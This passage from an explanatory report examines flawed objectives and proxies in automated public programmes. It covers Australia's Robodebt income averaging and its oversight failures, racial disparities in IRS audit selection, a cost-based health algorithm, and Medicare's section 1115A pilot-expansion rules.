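Robodebt involved no machine learning, and staff averaged people's income by hand before the computer system was ready. The case still matters for AI because the department used averaged income as a proxy for the fortnightly income that the law required, and a statistical model can use an equally poor proxy that is much harder to spot. The fault was in the rule, one of the four layers of a programme, while most of the later corrections dealt with the decision process and remedies around it.

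### Corrections from 2015 to 2019

Human Services had used averaging for decades, but its guidelines allowed the method only as a last resort. Staff first asked the person for payslips, and if none arrived, they used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They could investigate only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies found each year. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers and left people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from six years earlier. It planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, some 39 times as many as before.

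A 2015 pilot tested the new approach on 2,600 people. Glenn reports that 69.6% of the reviews produced a debt. Only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures. About 2% appealed, below the normal rate. Eight appeals had been decided by the time of the department's report on the pilot, and seven of them changed the debt, mostly by small amounts. That report is dated 25 August 2015, eight weeks after Human Services began applying the approach to 100,000 cases. The department later told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate.

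The automated system began with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and expanded fully in September. The first letters gave people 21 days to respond and left out the specialist help line's phone number. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017.

Glenn opened an investigation in January 2017, and Human Services soon added the help line to its letters, sent the initial letters by registered post and gave people 28 days from receipt to reply. It began to accept bank statements through the website and sent cases to staff if the person disputed any part of the assessment. It also stopped adding the recovery fee automatically for people who responded.

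Glenn welcomed these changes in his April 2017 report and made eight more recommendations. The table shows what each could have done for the imaginary woman with the A$4,550 debt.

| Recommendation | Effect on her debt |
|---|---|
| Reassess some of the recovery fees | Could remove the A$455 fee |
| Explain averaging in the letters | She may realise that she must give fortnightly figures |
| Explain averaging on the website | The same, if she logs on |
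| Help people get evidence from employers and banks | Could cancel the debt, if she asks for help and the records survive |
| Keep the help line staffed and train employees | Quicker correction, if she calls |
| Offer staff help to more groups of vulnerable people | None, unless she belongs to one of them |
| Consider phoning vulnerable people who do not reply | None, unless staff have identified her as vulnerable |
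| Evaluate the system and consider how to avoid collecting too much, before expanding it | Could lead the department to abandon averaging |

If she had moved house and never seen a letter, she would probably still have owed A$4,550 under the first seven recommendations. On the day Glenn published his report, Senator Rachel Siewert objected in the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) that the system was still averaging irregular incomes.

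Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked whether the departments had carried out the recommendations and found "significant progress". Averaging continued.

Individual appeals had not stopped the averaging either. Beach notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in many cases. Such a decision could cancel one person's debt while the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

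Legal advice and the courts ended Robodebt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, more than two and a half years after Glenn's report. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

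### Why the scheme looked repaired

In early 2017 critics claimed that the system had a 20% error rate. Glenn rejected that description. About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy, and he found this reassuring because the old manual process had produced a similar figure.

But the two figures measured different things. Under the manual process, if someone did not answer, an official could ask their employer. Robodebt averaged the person's income instead, so the 20% included only people who had replied and cleared themselves.

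In a hypothetical case, Human Services writes to 1,000 people who owe nothing but whose irregular incomes would produce debts under averaging. They respond as people did in the pilot. Of the 400 who reply, 200 accept the annual figure and 200 enter their real fortnightly earnings. The department clears the 200 who entered their earnings and sends false debts to the other 800. The share with no debt is 20%, although every debt is wrong. That share could also be 20% if all 800 debts were right, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

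Now suppose better letters persuade 800 people to reply, and only 80 of them accept the annual figure. The department clears 720 people and sends 280 false debts instead of 800. Complaints would probably fall too, partly because 200 of the remaining 280 never replied, and some of them may not know about the debt until a collector contacts them. A manager watching complaints, call waiting times and response rates would see the scheme steadily improve.

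However, in six complaints that Glenn's office investigated and used as case studies, Human Services later reduced the debts by hand from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717, or by 92%. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the average error across all debts was probably smaller, but these cases were a good reason to check the others.

### What the Ombudsman was told

Government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, according to findings Beach quotes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. A minute to ministers in February 2015 still mentioned the need for new legislation. By 3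 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

Glenn needed that history in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the Royal Commission's findings on what he received instead. At a meeting on 16 January, Serena Wilson, a senior official, did not tell the Ombudsman's representatives that the 2014 advice existed. The Ombudsman later received it with a new legal advice, which the Royal Commission found was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. An accompanying explanation falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that the departments had since adjusted how they would use averaging. Officials withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that both claims were false.

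The anti-corruption commission investigated separately and concluded that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against another official, Mark Withnell, for misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and found no corrupt conduct by four other people. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it did not have enough evidence that a criminal court could accept.

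Human Services also withheld material that the Ombudsman had formally requested, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

The deception only partly explains the weakness of Glenn's report. He knew the law set benefits by fortnightly income, and he quoted the department's guidelines, which warned that averaging could give incorrect results. But he wrote that the system's business rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. He told the inquiry that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that a draft included questions about legality that were missing from the final version.

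The Royal Commission criticised Glenn for not seeking or recommending outside legal advice. It found that his report, by avoiding the legal question, gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reported. Human Services could point to an independent investigation that had found the debts accurate on the information available and had mainly recommended better service. This made it easier to continue averaging, even though Glenn had asked the department to re-examine the risk of collecting too much.

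### Refunds and compensation

The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. After abandoning income averaging, it promised to refund this money and cancel the remaining debts. The Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, which Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

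| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts that the government collected and must refund | 751 |
| Debts that it claimed but did not collect | 1,012 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Compensation under the second settlement | Up to 475 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to 73.5 |
| Total | About 2,424 |

The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches this total. But more than A$1 billion of that is money the government never collected and had no right to. The refunds, compensation and costs come to about A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

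About 125,000 people have registered for the second settlement. People from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750, unless staff later recalculated the debt and found that they owed at least as much as was collected. Those people, and people who repaid nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and people close to someone who died can claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

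### Could better service have been enough?

The argument that no improvement in service could have repaired Robodebt has four premises:

1. The law sets a person's benefit by their income in each fortnight.
2. Averaging can give the wrong fortnightly income whenever someone's earnings vary, and so create a false debt.
3. Better letters, longer deadlines and more help reduce the number of people whose income the department averages, but they do not change the result for the rest.
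4. Some people will always be among the rest, because they have moved, cannot cope with the paperwork or once worked for a business that has closed.

If all four are true, some people will receive false debts even when every official follows the procedure perfectly.

An annual total is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the department's own guidelines required evidence that a debt existed. Human Services also had the power to get better information from employers and had chosen to stop using it. The scheme therefore cannot be defended on the grounds that an agency has to decide on the information it has and that people should not escape a debt by ignoring letters. Glenn partly accepted that argument, although he also asked the department to reconsider who should bear the risk of incomplete information.

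The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because officials would not have needed to average anyone's income if they had obtained payroll records for everyone who did not reply. But this would have been a new rule, under which the department could not claim a debt without fortnightly evidence. It would also have required far more staff or far fewer cases, either of which would have reduced the expected savings.

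Service improvements still helped. In the example of 1,000 people, they cut the number of false debts from 800 to 280. But if Human Services then wrote to three times as many people, the number would rise to 840, more than before the improvements. Expanding a system can therefore cancel the benefit of better service when the underlying rule is wrong.

### A check against payslips

A different kind of monitoring could probably have exposed the faulty rule early, although better service could not correct it. Glenn suggested that Human Services test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied. In his formal recommendation, he asked more vaguely for a comprehensive evaluation.

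A monitor could have picked 400 averaged debts at random, obtained payroll records from the employers and recalculated each debt. Staff used to investigate 50 times as many cases by hand each year. Even a random sample of 50 would have been enough to show that something was wrong. If one averaged debt in five was false, the chance of finding no false debts in that sample would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The department could have run this check during the 2015 pilot, more than a year before full automation.

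Some employers would have closed or lost their records. The monitor would have to report those cases separately, because leaving them out could make the debts look more reliable than they were. If neither the department nor the person can find out what that person earned in 2010, the department cannot show that the debt exists.

Whether a check catches the error depends on what it compares the debt with. An auditor who checked only whether the computer had averaged correctly would have approved the imaginary woman's A$4,550 debt, because the arithmetic is correct. Glenn's conclusion that debts were accurate on the information available had the same limitation. The payslip check works because it compares the debt with her fortnightly income, which the law requires the calculation to use.

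The sample would not have settled whether the scheme was lawful. If it had shown that 90% of averaged debts were within A$100 of the correct amount, a minister might have accepted larger errors in the other 10% to recover money. But the government still had no proper legal basis for claiming a debt from averaging alone, even if the amount was right. Answering that question required a lawyer whom the departments could not pressure or mislead.

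Officials already had warnings from the 2014 legal advice, the tribunal's decisions and the department's own guidelines, and they kept averaging income. A monitor reporting privately to the same officials might have achieved no more than the lawyers did. To achieve more, the findings would have had to be public, or the government would have had to commit in advance to suspending averaged debts if too many failed the check.

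The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit both the technical side and the fairness of automated decisions. It also recommended a legal duty for agency heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations, which a later bill proposed, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*. The commission further recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. For Robodebt, that might have worked faster than any sample, because a lawyer who read the averaging rule in 2015 could have compared it with the fortnightly income test before Human Services sent any letters.

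## Tax audits in the United States: changing what a live system looks for

Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, whereas the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, may legally look for any kind of mistake on a tax return. But its choice of which mistakes to look for contributed to its auditing Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as other taxpayers, although it never used race to select anyone. In 2023 the IRS began changing how it selects returns while continuing its audits.

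### How the IRS selects returns

When the IRS audits someone, it asks them to show that their tax return is correct. It conducts about 70% of audits by mail. The taxpayer has to send documents by a deadline, and if nothing arrives, the IRS generally disallows the claim. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) explains that some audits begin before the IRS has paid a refund, so the taxpayer has to wait for the money.

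Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so the government pays workers any part of the credit that exceeds the tax they owe. For 2014, a worker with three or more children could get up to $6,143. To count, a child must be related to the worker and have lived with them for more than half the year. Estimates put improper EITC payments at about 25% of the total, and many observers blame the complicated rules.

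An automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. The system combines fixed rules with risk scores, and draws on birth certificates and custody records as well as the return. No examiner reviews its selections. According to public documents, it is meant to find people who claim refundable credits they do not qualify for. The IRS has audited EITC claimants heavily since 1997, when the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement.

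### Estimating race without a record of it

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The study covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. Two of the researchers worked at the IRS and the Treasury. The team released its first results in January 2023, and the final version, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, had the same main finding.

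The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people:

**P(Black | names, area) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black)**

The researchers calculated the same product for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results so that they added up to 1. The formula assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race, which the researchers say is probably untrue.

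They then used these probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways. One method counts each person fractionally, so that someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The other fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

Two imaginary neighbourhoods of 1,000 taxpayers each show how the methods differ. In the first, the IRS audits six of the 200 Black taxpayers and eight of the 800 others. In the second, it audits 28 of the 800 Black taxpayers and three of the 200 others. Across both, the audit rate is 3.4% for Black taxpayers and 1.1% for the rest, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Suppose a researcher knows only each neighbourhood's racial make-up and its total audits (14 and 31). Dividing each person between the two groups in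 proportion to the neighbourhood's make-up gives a gap of 1.0 points, which is too low, while fitting a line to audit rates against the Black share of taxpayers gives 2.8 points, which is too high.

Elzayn and colleagues prove when this happens. If D is the true gap, Y is whether the IRS audits a person, B is whether the person is Black and b is the estimated probability, then with a large sample:

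**Splitting people gives D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)**

**Fitting a line gives D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)**

The first result is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often, perhaps because they tend to be poorer.

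To check both conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held for the whole sample and for EITC claimants. The researchers also used the voters' own answers to measure the gap in audit rates directly. With the sample weighted to resemble the country, the gap was 1.28 percentage points, compared with national estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 points. The average audit rate was about 0.5%.

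The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity. Allowing for errors in the data on names and areas widens it to 0.73–1.46 points, and using areas without names gives 0.70–1.74 points. The researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. The IRS and the Treasury later confirmed the disparity in their own research, according to TACRE (2024), the Treasury's advisory committee on racial equity.

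Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than other taxpayers, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants, but this explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among non-claimants, the gap was much smaller, at 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, though the upper figure is less reliable for this group.

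### Two taxpayers in opposite order

The researchers divided EITC claimants into groups by how much tax they had underreported. In every group, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often, so differences in underreporting do not explain the gap among claimants either. The researchers traced much of the gap to what the IRS was trying to find.

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two people. A cleaner reports her wages correctly but claims a nephew who lived with her for only five months, so her credits are $3,000 too high. A builder hides most of his income, which makes him look poor enough for a $400 credit and saves him another $12,000 in tax. An audit would have an 80% chance of finding her mistake and a 40% chance of finding his. Auditing her would cost $23, about what the IRS spends on an EITC return without substantial business income. Auditing him would cost $370, about what it spends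 on an EITC return with substantial business income.

| What the IRS ranks by | Cleaner | Builder | Audited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any error | 80% | 40% | Cleaner |
| Expected overclaimed credits | $2,400 | $160 | Cleaner |
| Expected underreported tax, including credits | $2,400 | $4,960 | Builder |
| Expected underreported tax per dollar of audit cost | $104 | $13 | Cleaner |

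The real groups differ in a similar way. Audits of randomly chosen EITC claimants suggest that about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants. The researchers think family structure is one likely reason. A man who supports his unmarried partner's child usually cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. But non-Black claimants were more likely to be among the largest underreporters of business income. About 0.2% of them were in the top 1% of underreporters, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

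The top row of the table is a less likely explanation for the real disparity, although Elzayn and colleagues listed it as a cause in January 2023. They wrote that the IRS would audit more Black taxpayers if it tried to minimise the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave a tax bill unchanged. In their July 2024 manuscript, they found no consistent effect. Ranking by the chance of an error instead of the amount widened the gap when the model looked for all underreported tax, but narrowed it when the model looked only for overclaimed credits. The Dependent Database looks for overclaimed credits, so ranking by likelihood does not seem to explain the disparity in IRS audits.

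### What other objectives would find

Ordinary audits have the selective labels problem, but the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line for research. The researchers pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and used the audits of EITC returns to test other ways of choosing whom to audit.

For each objective, the researchers ran two simulations. One ranked returns by what the random audits had found, which the IRS could never know in advance. The other ranked them by the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using largely the same information the IRS has. Every simulation selected 1.45% of EITC returns, the actual audit rate. The table uses the lower estimates of the racial gap.

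| Ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreporting found per year | Examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | | |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Actual credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
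| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

The details of the IRS's own algorithm are confidential, but the model that predicted credit errors came close to reproducing the real disparity, which is good evidence that the objective matters. Changing only the objective, to finding total underreporting, reversed the gap, so that the model would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. An agency can defend that on the grounds that non-Black claimants underreport the largest sums, but perfect information would produce a ratio of only about two, so the model's mistakes would now fall more heavily on non-Black taxpayers.

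Prediction errors also widen the existing gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest overclaims, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Missing data may be one reason for the difference. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child is related to the person claiming the credit, and the father's details are missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for others. As a result, a father who qualifies for the credit may appear ineligible.

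The researchers removed six inputs strongly associated with race from their model of credit errors. At the actual audit rate, the model then performed about as well as before, with a much smaller racial gap. The IRS may not be able to repeat this result with its own model, but it suggests that the agency could remove some of the disparity without deciding which kind of error matters most.

### Paying for harder audits

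If the IRS looked for total underreporting, the share of audited Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns with substantial business income would rise from about 3% to 93%. The IRS can often question a claim for a dependant by letter, but checking a builder's income takes more time and a better-trained examiner. Auditing an EITC return cost an average of $369.70 if it had substantial business income and $23.09 if it did not.

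In the simulations, spending the extra $121 million on examiners' time uncovers another $1.8 billion of underreported tax, or about $15 for every extra dollar. A more cautious estimate, based on the hours examiners spend on the thorough research audits, gives about $6. Both figures count the adjustments examiners recommend, before any reductions from appeals and unpaid bills, but the return is still high. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the disparity need not conflict with finding unpaid tax efficiently.

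That conclusion depends on the IRS having more money to spend. The $13 million budget that covers roughly 410,000 cheap audits would cover only about 40,000 expensive ones. Each expensive audit would have to find more than $55,000 to match the $2.3 billion from the cheap audits, but the simulated average is about $10,000. An agency with a fixed budget and a target for total dollars therefore has a reason to keep doing the cheap audits. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

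The IRS also has cheaper options. It could send more letters asking business owners to document their deductions, an approach it planned to study in 2023. It could also rank returns by total underreporting while keeping the current share of audits for returns with substantial business income. In the simulations, this produces a smaller gap than the real one, though Black taxpayers make up more of the people selected than they would if the IRS could choose any return.

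The low cost of mail audits is also partly misleading. They cost the IRS least when a person never replies and the IRS refuses the credit. Some of those people qualify for the money, just as some people who ignored Robodebt's letters owed nothing. Black taxpayers are also less likely to reply, so a comparison that counts only examiners' hours leaves out the credits they lose.

### What the IRS changed

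In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He said the IRS was considering whether to select returns for broader tax issues instead of focusing on overclaimed Earned Income Tax Credits (EITC).

Four months later, Werfel (2023) sent members of Congress a list of changes. From October, the IRS would conduct substantially fewer mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other refundable credits. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, which its tests suggested would make selection more accurate and less unequal. It would also pilot two other ways of selecting EITC returns during the next filing season. In *Prepared Remarks* to the Treasury's advisory committee that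 month, he promised to publish the results of both pilots. He did not commit the IRS to the broader objective he had mentioned in May.

Cutting the number of EITC audits helps claimants of every race and narrows the racial gap among all taxpayers, but it doesn't change how claimants are ranked for audit. Suppose the IRS audited half as many EITC claimants of every race. Using the lower estimates, the audit rate would fall from 3.0% to 1.5% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others. Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. Among all taxpayers, however, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, because EITC audits would make up a smaller part of the total.

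The new treatment of children's addresses could reduce the gap among claimants too, since it changes who gets a high score. But if the IRS still looked only for credit errors, the builder in the example would stay near the bottom of the list.

### A success measure that rewards silence

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the selection process in April 2024. It found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, FedScoop reported. Some of the risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The IRS met every year to review the system, but according to Journal of Accountancy, these reviews did not consider all the data and assumptions that could reveal unequal treatment.

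The no-change rate is the share of audits that end with no change to the tax return. The IRS treats a low rate as a sign that it is choosing the right returns, and it plans future audits partly on past results. But it counts an audit as a "change" even if the taxpayer never replies and loses the credit by default. One of the six recommendations in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* was that the IRS calculate the rate without these cases.

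An invented example shows how much this could matter. The IRS audits 100 returns of each of two types.

| Result | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply, credit refused | 60 | 10 |
| Reply, and the IRS finds an error | 20 | 60 |
| Reply, and the return is correct | 20 | 30 |
| No-change rate, all audits | 20% | 30% |
| No-change rate, replies only | 50% | 33% |

By the IRS's measure, type A returns are the better target, so next year's plan would include more of them. But among people who replied, half of those with type A returns had done nothing wrong, compared with a third of those with type B. If Black taxpayers file more of the type A returns, the measure would lead the IRS to audit more Black taxpayers because of unanswered letters. The corrected rate is imperfect, since some people may not reply because they know they would lose, but it would stop the IRS from counting every unanswered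 letter as a success. The IRS agreed that it should deal with the problems GAO had found.

Another check came from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (May 2025) confirms that the agency had cut the number of audits and changed how it selected cases. TIGTA also recommended that the IRS define measures of success and start monitoring whether it was reducing the racial disparity, because the IRS had changed a live system without first deciding how to measure whether the change worked.

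Elzayn and colleagues' data end with returns for 2018, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed as of 2026. Finding out would require the results of the two pilots and new race estimates for returns audited since October 2023. The researchers' method can produce these estimates without asking anyone's race, and the random audits could show what each new selection method misses.

Funding for the harder audits has also shrunk. A 2022 law gave the IRS $45.6 billion for enforcement over a decade, but Congress had cut that to $3.8 billion by March 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS high-income taxpayer audits in doubt after layoffs*. The number of examiners who conduct in-person audits had already fallen by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019. Even if the IRS adopted the broader objective, it might not have the staff to pursue it.

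### When cost stands in for illness

Changing the objective was simpler in a health care case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

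Cost is a poor proxy for need when people have unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $5,000. The software would give the first patient priority for help, even if it predicted both costs perfectly.

At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new target that included patients' health removed most of the measured bias.

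The hospitals did not have to change their purpose, because they had always wanted to help the sickest patients. The IRS has a harder choice. Overclaimed credits are a real loss that it has good reason to pursue, and better data cannot determine how much effort they deserve compared with hidden business income. Congress does not require the IRS to give these credits priority, so the agency's leaders can change the objective themselves, but they would have to defend the decision to lawmakers who worry about improper payments.

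### Thresholds, targets and payment

While a programme is running, an agency can change how far down a ranked list it goes (the threshold), what the list ranks people by (the target), or what the people using the list gain from each choice (payment). These changes have very different effects.

The IRS will audit both the cleaner and the builder if it lowers its threshold far enough, and may audit neither if it raises it. To rank the builder ahead of the cleaner, it has to change the target.

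Changing the software's target may not be enough if contractors are paid in a way that conflicts with it. Suppose the IRS ranked returns by total underreporting and hired a contractor to do the audits for 10% of whatever it found. The contractor would expect to earn $240 from the cleaner and $496 from the builder. After audit costs of $23 and $370, it would keep $217 and $126, so it would rather audit the cleaner. With the same software and target but a 20% share, it would keep $457 and $622, and prefer the builder. Similarly, where vendors earn money only from refusals, as in WISeR, an agency could improve the software's target and still reward the wrong decisions.

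It is debatable whether a new target or payment rule is a correction or a redesign. One argument for calling it a correction is that much of the system stays in place. The IRS would keep its legal powers, computer systems and appeals process, and it could introduce a new ranking between filing seasons. It wouldn't need new training data, because its random audits already record every kind of error. A payment rule can be even easier to change, since it may take only a contract amendment and no new code.

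The opposite view is that changing the target creates a new programme, because the IRS would audit mostly different people, for different reasons, using examiners with different skills, at about ten times the cost. Tests of the old system would be little help in judging the new one. A payment rule can change a programme just as much, even if the software stays the same, because vendors may hire different staff, spend less time on each case or avoid difficult ones. On this view, calling the change a correction mainly helps the agency avoid the scrutiny that a new programme would get.

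The second answer is more convincing on testing. An agency can estimate much of the effect of a new threshold from its existing ranking, provided it has checked some cases below the old cut-off. It can test a new target on past cases only if it has a random sample like the IRS's. It can learn much less about a new payment rule from past cases, because they don't show how people will respond to it, so it would have to try the rule on a small scale first. The agency can keep the old version running while it tests the new one, although the old version's mistakes will keep affecting people until the test is over.

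## When a Medicare pilot may be enlarged

CMS may later want to extend WISeR, its trial of a new way to pay reviewers, to more states or treatments. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, sets conditions for doing so. Congress passed the section in 2010 to create the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, the part of CMS that runs WISeR. The center tests new ways of paying for and delivering care, aiming to spend less without reducing quality.

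### What section 1115A requires

The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees CMS, may waive many of Medicare's rules to run a test. CMS relied on this power in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) to require prior authorization for services that did not previously need it.

A test doesn't have to save money at first. But once it has begun, the Secretary must end or modify it unless the Secretary finds that it is likely to improve quality without raising spending, cut spending without lowering quality, or improve quality and cut spending. CMS's Chief Actuary must certify the spending part of that finding. Congress set no deadline for the finding, so a test could run for years before the Secretary makes it.

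The Secretary must also evaluate every test and publish the results "in a timely fashion". The evaluation must cover changes in spending and the quality of care, including outcomes for individual patients.

Taking the evaluation into account, the Secretary may then expand the test, even to the whole country, if it meets three conditions:

1. The Secretary expects the expansion to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without increasing spending.
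2. The Chief Actuary certifies that it would not increase Medicare's net spending.
3. The Secretary determines that it would not "deny or limit the coverage or provision of benefits".

The Secretary has to expand the test through rulemaking, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

Although the Chief Actuary also works for CMS, the Secretary must get that official to certify the spending estimate. No second official has to certify the findings on quality and benefits.

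The law bars courts from reviewing which tests the Secretary chooses, where they take place, how large they are, how long they last and whether an expansion meets the conditions. A patient could still appeal if her own treatment were refused, but she probably could not ask a judge to decide that the evidence for expanding WISeR was too weak. It is less clear whether the bar would protect a Secretary who skipped a step, for instance by expanding a test nationwide without any certification.

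### Prior authorization for ambulance trips

CMS has taken a prior-authorization pilot through this process before. Medicare pays for some patients to travel by ambulance to regular appointments such as dialysis. Mathematica (2022), the research company that evaluated the pilot, reports that CMS and the health department's inspector general had identified these trips as vulnerable to improper use. An ambulance company needed approval for trips after a patient's third round trip, according to the American Ambulance Association's *CMS Announces Timeline for National Expansion of Prior Authorization* (2021). If the company did not request approval, its claims were subject to review before payment.

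The ambulance prior authorization pilot, like WISeR, was a test under section 1115A, according to CMS's *Proposed Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport (RSNAT) Prior Authorization Process*. Almost seven years passed between the pilot's start in the first three states and a timetable for the whole country.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | CMS starts the pilot in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina |
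| January 2016 | CMS adds five states and the District of Columbia, as a 2015 law required |
| February 2018 | CMS publishes the first interim evaluation |
| March 2018 | The Chief Actuary certifies that expansion would reduce spending |
| September 2020 | CMS publishes the second interim evaluation and announces nationwide expansion |
| May 2021 | Mathematica completes the final evaluation |
| August 2021 | CMS publishes a timetable for the remaining states, after a delay caused by the pandemic |

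Spitalnic's *Certification of Medicare Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport* (2018) projected that the savings would far exceed the cost of running the reviews. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*, the Secretary relied on this certification and the interim evaluations to find that the pilot met the legal conditions.

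For the final evaluation, *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model*, Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021) compared the pilot states with matched states where companies did not need approval. They used Medicare data from 2012 to 2019, which covered at least three years before and four years after the pilot began in each state. They concentrated on patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, who accounted for more than 85% of claims for these trips. They also interviewed patients and contractors, visited sites, held focus groups and ran an online survey.

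Among these patients, the pilot reduced use of the ambulance trips by 72% and spending on them by $746 million. The second interim evaluation had estimated a 63% reduction in use, as LaPointe reported when CMS announced the expansion.

The evaluators found no sign of harm. CMS's summary of the second interim evaluation reports no effect on emergency department visits, emergency ambulance use, unplanned hospital admissions or deaths. The evaluators also found no effect on kidney patients' access to dialysis or on hospital stays for complications.

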